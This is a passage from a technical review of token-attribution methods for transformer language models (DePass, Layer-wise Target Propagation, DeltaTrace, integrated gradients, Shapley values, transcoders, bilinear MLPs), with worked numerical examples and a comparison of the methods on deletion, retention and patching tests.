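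Hong and colleagues acknowledge the rule's "heuristic origin" and test two alternatives. "Linear-norm" subtracts the lowest score from every score and divides by the total. In the two-token example, this turns 3 and −2 into 5 and 0, so token A gets everything. It makes the problem with irrelevant tokens worse, because 1,000 tokens with a score of 0 would each count as 2 and together receive 99.8% of the output. "Linear-weighted" divides the activation in proportion to the scores themselves. This appears to be the ratio rule, and it gives nothing to a token with a score of 0.

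The softmax rule did best in their test. On factual prompts with Llama 2 7B, masking the top-ranked 10% of tokens changed the answer's probability by 80.8% with softmax, 64.8% with linear-norm and 59.4% with linear-weighted, where a larger change means a better ranking. Linear-weighted came last even though it treats irrelevant tokens correctly. One possible reason is that this ratio rule produces large shares of opposite sign, and small errors in these could change the ranking after many layers. The test also used short prompts, where irrelevant tokens receive a much smaller share of the output than they would in a long document.

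### Choosing between the two branches of a gated block

The DePass equations describe a plain MLP block, in which each neuron has one set of input weights. Hong and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models in their experiments, and neurons in those models have two sets, one for the gate and one for the content. To apply the formula to these models, we have to decide which branch supplies the scores.

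Jantsch and colleagues designed Layer-wise Target Propagation for gated blocks and send credit through both branches. With $s$ for the gate's input, $\phi(s)$ for the activated gate and $u$ for the content, a neuron outputs $\phi(s)\,u$, and the method treats this product in two ways:

1. On the content branch, which they call the up-projection, it freezes the activated gate. The output is then linear in $u$.
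2. On the gate branch, it freezes the content and replaces $\phi(s)$ by the line through the origin with slope $\phi(s)/s$. This is the ratio rule again.

Each branch alone accounts for the neuron's whole output. Adding them would count the output twice, so the method multiplies the content branch by a weight $p$ and the gate branch by $1-p$. Any value of $p$ gives a complete split of the MLP block. The method as a whole is incomplete only because of how it treats the attention softmax.

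In the earlier example of a gated neuron, token A supplied 2 of the activated gate and 1 of the content, and token B supplied 1 and 4. The output was $3\cdot5=15$. Those gate parts are what the ratio rule gives if the gate's input is 3.13 and two thirds of it comes from A. The shares depend on $p$ as follows:

| Weight $p$ on the content branch | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
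| 0.7 | 5.1 | 9.9 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 15 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The weight $p$ determines how much of each cross term goes to A and how much to B. The product of A's gate and B's content is 8. The content branch assigns all of it to B, while the gate branch assigns all of it to A. Setting $p=0.5$ splits it equally, with 4 going to each.

Token A ranks first if $p$ is below 0.36, and token B ranks first if it is above. B therefore ranks first at the default of 0.5 that Jantsch and colleagues chose, but A would rank first at about 0.2, the value that worked best for ranking heads and neurons.

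Jantsch and colleagues also say that the method may be less accurate for circuits with strongly coupled parts, because it leaves out second-order effects. The cross terms are one such effect. The method includes them in the total, but a token's share doesn't show how much of it depends on another token being present.

### Why a perfect reconstruction is not enough

Golden's frozen linear maps, described earlier, give all the credit in a gated block to the content branch, which corresponds to $p=1$. For a plain GELU neuron, he freezes $\Phi(z)$ or a close approximation, which gives the same shares as the ratio rule. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) gives a later account of these maps.

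In software, he *detaches* the frozen quantities, so that the program treats them as constants when it computes the matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. With one matrix $J_i$ for each input token, the reconstruction is

$$y=\sum_i J_i\,x_i^0 ,$$

where $y$ is the output embedding, the final vector from which the model calculates its logits.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the difference between the two sides was about $10^{-14}$ times as long as $y$. This is roughly 50 times the rounding unit, so the reconstruction is as accurate as the arithmetic allows. Golden shows the reconstruction for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and for several others.

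The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing detached, gives a poor reconstruction because it counts products more than once. For the gated neuron, multiplying the ordinary derivatives by the inputs gives 32.0 instead of 15.0, with 15.0 coming through the content and 17.0 through the gate.

As noted earlier, a tiny error confirms only that the split is complete. Every row of the last table reconstructs the gated neuron equally well. The same is true for a whole model. For "The capital of France is", let $x_1$ be the embedding of "The" and $y$ the output embedding. We can define

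$$J_1=\frac{y\,x_1^{\top}}{x_1^{\top}x_1}$$

and set the matrices of all other tokens to zero. Multiplying $J_1$ by $x_1$ gives exactly $y$, so this map has no reconstruction error either, and it gives "The" all the credit for "Paris". Golden's matrices come from the network's own weights and this one doesn't, but the reconstruction error is no help in choosing between them.

As further evidence, Golden reports that a few directions account for most of what the matrices do. For the first token of 100 short phrases, the average *stable rank*, which is 1 for a matrix with a single output direction, was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. Golden also reports that the main directions resemble meaningful words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", these words included "bridge", "highway" and "exit".

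Second, the matrices can steer a model. Golden computed them at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of another prompt, "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued the prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden regards this as evidence that the matrices capture real semantic representations.

These results suggest that the matrices contain useful information about the model's next prediction, but they are weaker evidence about which token was responsible for it. The artificial matrix for "The" also has a stable rank of 1, and its two directions correspond to the predicted token and to "The". A matrix with nearly one output direction pushes almost any input along the same line, so it could steer a model even if the attribution to a token were wrong.

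Golden argues that having a map that holds only at one input matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and nobody needs the map for the points in between. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe one run. But replacing "France" with "Italy" also gives a sequence of actual tokens, with its own matrices, and the original prompt's matrices can't be used to predict the model's output for the new one.

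## Rules that use a second run, and models with replaced MLP blocks

To find out what a model would do without "France" in the prompt, we have to run it again. Some attribution rules use this second run and divide the difference between the two outputs among the tokens. Other methods instead replace the model's MLP blocks with parts that are easier to divide.

### A line through two runs

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, explain a response that the model has already written. They score it once after the original prompt and once after a *reference* prompt, in which the end-of-sequence token replaces every token they want to explain. The response $y_1,\dots,y_L$ is the same in both runs. Its score is

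$$F=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t\mid \text{prompt},\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

and the quantity to divide is $\Delta F$, the original score minus the reference score. If $\Delta F$ is positive, the masked tokens made the response more probable.

For an activation function, DeltaTrace uses the *secant*, the straight line through the two points that the neuron reached in the two runs. With primes for the reference run, token $k$'s share of the change in the neuron's output is

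$$\frac{\phi(z)-\phi(z')}{z-z'}\,(z_k-z_k').$$

If the two inputs are equal, the tangent slope replaces the fraction. The shares always add up to $\phi(z)-\phi(z')$, but they depend on the reference. The table shows the rule applied to the GELU neuron that receives 3 from token A and −2 from token B.

| Reference parts from A and B | Reference output | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
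| 0 and −2 (A masked) | −0.046 | 0.887 | 0 | 0.887 |
| 3 and 0 (B masked) | 2.996 | 0 | −2.155 | −2.155 |
| 0 and 0 (both masked) | 0 | 2.524 | −1.683 | 0.841 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (both masked) | 0.841 | 2.708 | −2.708 | 0 |

Masking one token at a time gives the exact effect of removing each one, which none of the single-run rules matched for both tokens. If we mask both and their parts fall to zero, the secant passes through the origin and we get the ratio rule again. The last row is closer to what happens in practice, because the end-of-sequence token has its own embedding and so usually still contributes something.

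A second run therefore doesn't always solve the problem of strong inhibition. Suppose B contributes −8 and switches the neuron off. If we mask only B, it gets a credit of −2.996, the full amount it suppressed. If we mask both tokens and their parts fall to zero, the neuron outputs almost nothing in either run, and both tokens get almost no credit.

### When attention weights and values both change

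Masking a token changes the attention weights as well as the vectors they multiply. Let $o=\sum_j a_jv_j$ be a head's output, and write $\Delta$ for the original value minus the reference value. Substituting $a_j=a_j'+\Delta a_j$ and $v_j=v_j'+\Delta v_j$ into the original output and subtracting the reference output gives

$$\Delta o=\sum_j\big(a_j'\,\Delta v_j+\Delta a_j\,v_j'+\Delta a_j\,\Delta v_j\big).$$

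The last term is an interaction term. Liang and colleagues give half of it to each factor, as in the earlier two-run formula for gated neurons:

$$\Delta o=\sum_j\Big(\frac{a_j+a_j'}{2}\,\Delta v_j+\frac{v_j+v_j'}{2}\,\Delta a_j\Big).$$

So the average weight multiplies the change in the value, and the average value multiplies the change in the weight.

In the earlier example, information from "capital" raised the weight on "France" from 0.5 to 0.9, and "France" had a transformed value of 10. If the reference masks only "capital" and the values stay the same, the change in weight contributes $0.4\cdot10=4$, which is all of the increase from 5 to 9. If the reference also masks "France" and its value falls to 2, the output rises from 1 in the reference to 9 in the original. The change in value then contributes $0.7\cdot8=5.6$ and the change in weight contributes $6\cdot0.4=2.4$. Assigning the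 whole joint term to the value would instead give 7.2 to the value and 0.8 to the weight, while assigning it to the weight would give 4 to each.

DeltaTrace then carries the change in weights back through the softmax to the scores. The tangent rule used the slope $a_j(v_j-o)$. Liang and colleagues replace the weight with the *logarithmic mean* of the two runs' weights,

$$\ell_j=\frac{a_j-a_j'}{\ln a_j-\ln a_j'},$$

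and use the slope

$$\ell_j\Big(\bar v_j-\frac{\sum_i\ell_i\bar v_i}{\sum_i\ell_i}\Big),$$

where $\bar v_j$ is the average of the two values. If only "capital" changes, the logarithmic means are 0.68 for "France" and 0.25 for "The", and the slope for the score of "France" is 1.82. Multiplying by the score change of 2.2 gives 4.0. The tangent rule, with its slope of 0.9, found only half of this.

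Queries and keys also share their joint term equally, as do the gate and content branches of a SwiGLU block. For the gated neuron with an output of 15, an all-zero reference gives 6.5 to token A and 8.5 to token B, the same as a weight of 0.5 on each branch.

DeltaTrace also uses a two-run rule for normalisation, so it doesn't freeze the scale. In the earlier RMSNorm example, token 2 supplied only the second entry of (3, 4), so the frozen split gave it no credit for the first entry of the output. With token 2 set to zero in the reference run, the two-run rule gives it −0.57 for that entry, which is how much token 2 lowers it.

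### One backward pass

Each of these rules writes an operation's change in output as a fixed matrix $D$ times its change in input, $\Delta v=D\,\Delta u$. DeltaTrace starts at the response score with a slope of 1 and goes back through the model, multiplying by the transpose of each matrix. If $m_v$ is the slope vector at an operation's output, then

$$m_v^{\top}\Delta v=m_v^{\top}D\,\Delta u=(D^{\top}m_v)^{\top}\Delta u .$$

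The amount being divided is the same on both sides, so it stays the same all the way down to the embeddings. There, token $k$'s score is the dot product of its slope vector with the difference between its original and reference embeddings, and the scores add up to $\Delta F$.

The algorithm is target propagation with matrices built from two runs. It leaves no constant at the softmax, so it keeps the completeness that Layer-wise Target Propagation loses. But completeness now applies to the difference between two runs, and the proof works for any matrices that satisfy $\Delta v=D\,\Delta u$, so the 7.2 and 0.8 split of the attention output would also satisfy completeness. For models with linear attention, which read from a running memory instead of comparing all pairs of tokens, Liang and colleagues calculate each layer's memory updates twice, assigning the joint terms in opposite ways, and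 average the results.

Tokens that are the same in both runs, including every response token, have no change in embedding, so their scores are zero. DeltaTrace can therefore explain a long piece of reasoning without credit stopping at the reasoning tokens, a problem that FlashTrace handles with extra hops.

DeltaTrace's extra memory grows linearly with the number of tokens, because it recomputes attention weights in small blocks and never stores the full table. For $N$ tokens and head vectors of length $d_h$, it stores on the order of $Nd_h$ numbers per head. The arithmetic is still quadratic in $N$, on the order of $N^2d_h$. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace's two forward runs and backward pass took 11.4 seconds in total, compared with 12.2 seconds for FlashTrace with one hop. Peak memory was 18.8 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.5 GB for FlashTrace.

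The reference affects both the total and how it is divided. As with other kinds of removal, part of $\Delta F$ may reflect the model's reaction to an unusual input, here a prompt full of end-of-sequence tokens. Masking the tokens together measures their joint effect. If two sentences both state the answer, masking either one alone may not change the score, but masking both lowers it. DeltaTrace divides that joint drop, so both sentences can get credit. This is sensible if we want to know what the model relied on, but the attribution scores don't predict the effect of removing one sentence.

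### Integrated gradients inside a layer

Integrated gradients also compares an input with a reference, called a baseline. For a single activation function, the result depends only on the two ends of the straight path from the baseline to the input, so a zero baseline gives the same shares as the ratio rule.

In 2023, Kobayashi and colleagues used integrated gradients to carry token contributions through MLP blocks. They call DecompX's treatment of the activation function a coarse approximation and say theirs involves no approximation. But the two treatments give the same shares whenever the parts are the same, so the methods differ elsewhere, such as in how they handle biases. Kobayashi and colleagues also estimated the integral numerically and warned that their analysis would take a lot of computing resources for models with billions of parameters. Using the ratio directly would avoid the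 integration but would still require storing a vector for every pair of positions.

In their results, the MLP blocks in BERT-base and GPT-2 tended to amplify links between pieces of the same word and between words that form a phrase. In the third layer of GPT-2, for example, the MLP increased the contribution of "rather" to the position of "than". How often two word pieces occur together explained little of this amplification, with rank correlations between 0.06 and 0.14 in BERT-base.

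Most of the change came from a few dimensions. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest normalisation scales, the average change in ranking, measured as 1 minus the rank correlation, fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. Later steps undid much of the change because normalisation shrinks these dimensions and, in most layers, the vector on the residual path was more than twice as long as the MLP's output. These findings concern vector lengths and don't measure effects on predictions.

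The path matters more when an operation has several inputs. For a gated neuron, integrating from zero gives the content branch a weight of

$$p=\frac{1}{\phi(s)}\int_0^1\phi(\alpha s)\,d\alpha ,$$

where $s$ is the gate's input. In the example with $s=3.13$, $p$ is 0.45, so token A gets 6.8 and token B gets 8.2. DeltaTrace uses 0.5 with the same reference because it treats the activation function and the multiplication as separate steps.

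Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, examined how such choices affect a whole BERT layer. Their method, Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, finds each token's share of each attention head's output, then each head's share of the layer's output, and multiplies the two. The method measures an output by how far that output has moved from its baseline value. They compared the result, on 1,700 sentences, with integrated gradients applied to the whole layer in one step.

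Suzuki and colleagues tried two attention baselines, using either a zero vector or a copy of the target position's own vector at every position. With the own-vector baseline for both attention and the whole layer, the average distance between the two sets of shares was 0.21. With zero as the whole-layer baseline, the best combination gave 0.77, about half the distance between two explanations that each give all the credit to a different token. They warn against comparing distances across whole-layer baselines. The own-vector baseline also gives the target position no credit, because its vector doesn't change along the path, so the two sets automatically match at that position. When they estimated the missing share and filled it in for both sets, the smallest distance was 0.78.

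Changing the MLP baseline made almost no difference, at most about 0.001 in the best combinations. This may be because they kept the residual stream at its actual value in that step, so only the attention output varied, and in BERT the attention output is smaller than the residual stream. They tested only BERT-base. They also say that a straight path can pass through inputs unlike any the model has seen.

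### Averaging over every order

A *Shapley value* is a token's average effect over all the orders in which we could add the tokens. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For the GELU neuron there are two orders:

| Order | Token A adds | Token B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 2.996 | −2.155 |
| B first, then A | 0.887 | −0.046 |
| Average | 1.941 | −1.100 |

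The averages add up to 0.841, as the ratio rule's shares do, but both averages are closer to zero. Shapley values also reflect strong inhibition. If B contributes −8, it adds −2.996 when it comes second and almost nothing when it comes first, so its share is about −1.5. The secant rule gave B almost no share when both tokens went to zero in the reference.

This extra information comes from evaluating the neuron with every subset of the tokens. Two tokens have 4 subsets, 15 tokens have 32,768, and 1,000 tokens have about $10^{301}$. Kobayashi and colleagues tried exact Shapley values and two sampling methods on BERT-tiny, the smallest model in their study. All three took more than 15 minutes on 15 tokens, while integrated gradients took less than a second. On ten short inputs, the two approaches gave similar estimates of how much the MLP blocks changed the ranking of tokens.

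For a whole network, each subset requires a forward run of the model. Computing shares for each neuron separately would avoid those runs, but Llama 3.1 8B has about 450,000 MLP neurons at every position, each with its own subsets to evaluate. Passing those shares through the layers also wouldn't generally give the Shapley values of the whole model, because a token's effect on one neuron can depend on its effect on other neurons.

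### Sparse features in place of MLP blocks

A *transcoder* is a network trained to imitate an MLP block. It has many hidden units, called features, but only a few are active on any input, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons. A *cross-layer transcoder* reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of several layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, then graphs how the active features affect one another and the prediction on a given prompt.

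For each prompt they also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales, which makes the effects between features linear, as *Paper of the Day*, a set of notes on the article, explains. Let $f_s$ be the activation of an earlier feature, $d_s$ the vector it writes, $J$ the frozen map from there to a later position, and $w_t$ the direction that a later feature reads. Before its activation function, the later feature receives

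$$h_t=\sum_s f_s\,\big(w_t^{\top}J\,d_s\big)+\text{terms for tokens, errors and biases}.$$

Each term in the sum is the direct effect of one feature on another. The formula is linear because the vectors $d_s$ stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the frozen map $J$ changes. The activation function of feature $t$ is still nonlinear, so the nonlinearity is now in which features are active and how strongly. *circuit-tracer*, a library for this method, computes the effects of features with nonzero activations. The graph can therefore omit a token that keeps a feature inactive, which is the inhibition problem again.

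The transcoders imitate the MLPs imperfectly, so the graph contains *error nodes*, which hold the difference between a real MLP's output and the transcoder's. If the true output along some direction is 0.84 and the features supply 0.80, the error node supplies 0.04. With the errors included, the frozen replacement matches the original run. The library lists error nodes only as sources of effects, so credit that reaches one stops there instead of continuing back to a token. If a tenth of the remaining credit stopped at error nodes in each of ten steps, about 35% would reach the tokens.

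Errors of this kind can be substantial. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports figures for sparse autoencoders, a related kind of dictionary that takes a block's output and reconstructs it. In a model with 335 million parameters, training a sparse autoencoder for 16 times as long reduced its normalised squared error only from 0.17 to 0.15. Deleting a block's output raises the model's loss, and the *loss recovered* is normally the share of that increase that the reconstruction avoids. It rose from 0.60 to 0.66. A transcoder has the harder task of predicting the output from the block's input.

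*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) objects that transcoders bypass the MLPs altogether. A transcoder could produce the right output by a different calculation, and the credit assigned to a token would then describe the transcoder's calculation rather than the MLP's. Researchers can check for this by setting a feature to a chosen value and seeing whether the model's output changes as the attribution graph predicts.

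### MLP blocks without an activation function

Bilinear MLPs keep the multiplication in a gated block and drop the activation function. Along an output direction of interest, the whole block is then a quadratic function of its input, $x^{\top}Qx$, where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix that Pearce and colleagues calculate from the weights alone. If the input is the sum of two tokens' parts,

$$x^{\top}Qx=x_A^{\top}Qx_A+x_B^{\top}Qx_B+2\,x_A^{\top}Qx_B .$$

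For the earlier gated neuron, these terms are 2, 4 and 9. We can read each one exactly, but the 9 is still a joint contribution from the pair.

Splitting such a term equally is better justified than usual for a quadratic function, because DeltaTrace's product rule, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give token $k$ the share $x_k^{\top}Qx$ when the reference is zero. Computing Shapley values for one block therefore takes a single product per token instead of an evaluation of every subset. Each share still depends on the other tokens' parts, so the block doesn't factorise exactly.

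Pearce and colleagues mostly use $Q$ in another way, by finding its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which give

$$x^{\top}Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i^{\top}x)^2 .$$

Different eigenvectors don't interact, but each square still contains products of different tokens' parts. A few eigenvectors are often enough to predict an output feature's strength. For most output features in three small language models, the strength predicted from the top two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the actual strength, counting only inputs on which the feature was active.

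In an example that Pearce and colleagues say they picked by hand, a feature in a six-layer model trained on children's stories makes positive words such as "good" more likely after a negation. This feature becomes active when one input feature signals a negation, such as "not", and another signals that a negative word is likely to follow. Neither input feature has much effect alone. Any division of credit between the two is a convention, even though the weights show exactly how they interact.

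Adding biases to both branches also gives the block linear terms, each of which belongs to a single token. Pearce and colleagues found that trained models often made little use of them. Depth is a bigger obstacle, because the maximum number of token parts multiplied together in a term doubles with each bilinear block, from two after the first to four after the second. Reading the interactions from the weights is therefore practical for one block at a time, and following them through the model still requires freezing attention and normalisation.

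Bilinear models performed only slightly worse in their tests. A six-layer bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a SwiGLU model trained on the same amount of data and 1.336 for one trained for the same time. They also converted TinyLlama, a trained SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually making its activation function linear over 120 million tokens and then training it on another 280 million. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept the original activation function, and the gap was still shrinking. Like removing LayerNorm, the conversion produces a different model, whose interaction terms may not match those of the original.

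## How well the contributions predict the effect of removing tokens

Contradictory splits can all be complete, so researchers usually test a method by removing tokens and rerunning the model. If the method gives influential tokens high scores, removing the high-scoring tokens should change the prediction more than removing others.

### Deletion and retention tests

The deletion test, used earlier on FlashTrace, removes the highest-scoring tokens in steps and records how quickly the answer's probability falls. A *retention test* keeps the highest-scoring tokens and removes the rest. If the ranking is good, the probability stays high even when only a few tokens are kept.

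Suppose a prompt has four tokens and the answer has a probability of 80%. Removing the one, two, three and four highest-scoring tokens lowers the probability to 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, an average of 10%. Keeping only those tokens instead gives 40%, 70%, 80% and 80%, an average of 67.5%. The difference between the averages, 57.5 points, is a combined score for the ranking.

A random ranking should score close to zero, because removing a random 30% of the tokens is the same as keeping a random 70%. In a short prompt it scores somewhat higher, because the retention average includes the complete prompt and the deletion average includes the empty one. So we should compare a method's score with a random ranking's score rather than with zero.

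Both tests use only the order of the tokens. Scores of 8, 1 and 0.5 give the same result as scores of 3, 2.9 and 2.8. The removals also accumulate, so the tests don't measure the effect of each token separately. And the result depends on what replaces a removed token, which varies between studies:

| Method tested | Models | Text | What replaces a removed token | What the test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
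| DecompX | BERT-base classifiers | Film reviews and three other tasks | BERT's mask token | Probability of the predicted label |
| DePass | Llama 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen2 | Factual prompts, Alice-and-Bob prompts | Nothing; the remaining tokens form a new prompt | Relative change in the answer's probability |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | Llama, Qwen, Mistral, GPT-2 Large | Factual prompts, questions on a passage, film reviews | A zero vector | Probability of the correct next token |
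| UNPACK | GPT-2 small | Sentences from the Pile | A zero vector | Probability of the next token |
| DeltaTrace | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | Retrieval, multi-step questions, maths | The end-of-sequence token | Log probability of a whole response |

### Predicting a single token or label

The 2023 tests of DecompX used BERT-base classifiers. BERT's training inputs contain mask tokens throughout, so the masked inputs were closer to its training data than most altered inputs are. On film reviews, Modarressi and colleagues found that masking DecompX's top tokens lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.63, averaged over all removal levels. The drop was 0.42 for ALTI and 0.34 for integrated gradients. Keeping only DecompX's top 10% of tokens lowered accuracy by just 2.6 points, from 92.9%.

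Jantsch and colleagues made the broadest comparison for current decoders. They used SQuAD questions, 1,000 short film reviews from IMDb, and Known 1000, a set of factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". For SQuAD and IMDb, they removed tokens only from the passage or review and left the question intact. The table gives the retention average minus the deletion average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The units appear to be percentages of the original probability.

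| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention over all layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Information flow routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
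| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Layer-wise Target Propagation scores best on all three datasets. DePass, whose contributions add up exactly to the logit, scores worse than both kinds of plain attention on all three. Its negative score on IMDb comes mostly from the retention test, where keeping its top tokens gave an average of 69.7, compared with 85.9 for keeping random tokens.

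Jantsch and colleagues write that their results on other models show the same ordering, but their scores include exceptions. DePass scored higher than Layer-wise Target Propagation on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B (20.50 versus 15.83), and so did mean attention on IMDb with Llama-2-7B (31.85 versus 26.32). With the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, Layer-wise Target Propagation was well ahead on Known 1000, at 31.03, and DePass scored 8.24, slightly below the random ranking's 9.79.

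Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 small with 300 ordinary sentences. They removed tokens once from most to least relevant and once from least to most, then measured the area between the two curves. This area was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for information flow routes, 0.066 for AttnLRP and −0.001 for a random ranking. Information flow routes nearly tied with UNPACK even though it ignores the predicted token. This suggests that a method can do well on this test by finding the tokens that matter to a position in general, without explaining why the model preferred one next token to another.

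### Removing misleading text

Hong and colleagues also tested whether DePass could find the words responsible for a wrong answer. They put a false statement before a question, which lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the CounterFact dataset from 57.52% to 10.16%. They then used linear classifiers for false statements, like the one described earlier, to choose which words to delete.

An earlier method, TACS, deletes the tokens at the positions where the classifiers detect a falsehood. DePass traces the vectors at those positions back to the input tokens they came from, and deletes the same number of those input tokens instead. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

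| Model | CounterFact, false statement intact | CounterFact, TACS | CounterFact, DePass | TruthfulQA, TACS | TruthfulQA, DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.16 | 25.68 | 43.13 | 43.57 | 46.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.88 | 13.06 | 34.90 | 49.33 | 53.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 | 71.48 | 76.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.51 | 33.29 | 55.62 | 74.54 | 76.87 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 3.51 | 17.75 | 43.32 | 60.10 | 51.90 |
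| Qwen2 7B | 6.54 | 23.91 | 29.68 | 68.42 | 64.87 |

DePass does better with every model on CounterFact. On TruthfulQA, it does better with all four Llama models but worse with both Qwen2 models. TruthfulQA questions have two options, so guessing would give 50%, and the 51.90% for the smaller Qwen2 model is barely above that.

The CounterFact result is useful evidence because it concerns a practical goal and not just a drop in probability. With Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the chosen tokens brought accuracy almost back to the 60.63% the model achieved when it was given no false statement. But the comparison has no control that deletes random tokens. Deleting any part of a short false sentence might stop it from misleading the model, so we don't know how much of the gain depends on choosing the right tokens.

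### Explaining a whole response

To test DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues kept the model's response fixed and replaced the prompt tokens with the end-of-sequence token in 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked. They rescaled the response's log probability to run from 1 for the full prompt to 0 for the fully masked one. RISE is the area under the curve of this rescaled value across the steps, and a smaller area means a better ranking. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on seven of the 13 tasks. In the retrieval tasks, the model has to find values stored under given keys in a long text.

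| Task | Information flow routes | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve 2 keys | 0.075 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Retrieve 4 keys | 0.115 | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Retrieve 8 keys | 0.371 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Retrieve 8 values of one key | 0.205 | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.075 | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MoreHopQA (combining facts) | 0.146 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
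| MATH | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |

DeltaTrace has the lowest RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace has the lowest on the other three, which are the tasks with several keys. DeltaTrace falls further behind as the number of keys grows, and with eight keys it also trails information flow routes and AttnLRP. It trails FlashTrace on the same three tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, so the weakness is probably not due to chance.

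The design of the test favours DeltaTrace. The method's reference run, with every source token masked, is also the final step of the deletion test, so DeltaTrace divides exactly the difference between the test's two endpoints, while the other methods explain something else. This doesn't guarantee a good ranking, because the early steps mask only a few tokens. But we would need results from replacing tokens with something other than the mask, such as random words, to know how much of DeltaTrace's lead remains.

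RISE, like the earlier tests, uses only the order of the tokens. A second measure, MAS, also penalises a method when the share of positive credit still in the prompt differs from the share of the score that remains. If removing tokens takes away half the credit but lowers the response's score by only 10%, the contributions were the wrong size. DeltaTrace had the lowest MAS on 11 of the 13 tasks.

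The researchers who built the retrieval tasks also marked the sentences that hold the answer, so the contributions can be checked without deleting tokens. For two keys, DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens included 67.2% of the marked evidence and FlashTrace's included 46.3%. DeltaTrace's share was also higher for four and eight keys, although its RISE was worse on all three tasks. The two measures can differ because the response's score also depends on words outside the marked sentences. They are also not fully comparable, because Liang and colleagues used three hops of FlashTrace to find evidence but one hop for RISE.

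The disagreement is even larger for AttnLRP on HotpotQA. It found all the supporting facts for 87.5% of questions, the highest share, but had the worst RISE of all seven methods. Its lead over DeltaTrace, at 85.4%, is only one question out of 48. Still, a method can find the sentences that a person would cite and rank individual tokens badly for the deletion test.

### Contributions and causal effects inside the model

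We can test contributions from heads and neurons in the same way. In their study of UNPACK, Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component influences the selections of later heads or MLPs. They then subtracted each component's output from the inputs of all later attention blocks, or of all later MLP blocks, and measured the rise in perplexity. Across five Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation within a layer between the scores and the rises in perplexity was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

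These high correlations don't validate UNPACK's token scores. The interaction scores are sums over 1,000 sentences, while a token score concerns one prediction. Components that write long vectors will tend to have high scores and large effects, so part of the correlation may reflect vector length alone. Chen and colleagues also chose five components in each layer that were spread across the range of scores, which makes a high rank correlation more likely than if they had chosen at random.

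The results on the Alice-and-Bob task show a clear gap between contribution and causal effect. The connections that earlier researchers had established by patching came near the top of UNPACK's ranking, but only after Chen and colleagues left out the first-layer heads. They then changed the prompts to use three different names, which removed the original task because no name repeated. Components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 (counting the first layer as layer 0) became 30 to 70 percentage points less likely to appear in the explanation, but first-layer components appeared about as often as before.

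The first layer seems to act like a bias, contributing to the prediction whatever the task. We can see this only by comparing two prompts, because in a single run a constant contribution looks the same as one that depends on the task. The comparison also requires a suitable control prompt, and Chen and colleagues say that none was available for another task, in which the model completes a range of years.

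The sign of a contribution can also mislead. In the Alice-and-Bob prompt, the second "Bob" makes the model less likely to predict "Bob". In GPT-2 small, UNPACK still assigns it 7.3% of the positive credit for predicting "Bob", probably because other heads copy the name from there. In the control prompts, the name in the same place receives 23.9% of the credit for predicting itself. The suppression therefore appears as a smaller share of the credit than in the control prompts, not as a negative score.

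Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with activation patching, using 200 Alice-and-Bob prompts and all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no causal effect, so their order was mostly noise. Among the heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and every score had the same sign as the patching effect. Scores from one run can therefore be a good guide to which heads matter, at least on this well-studied task.

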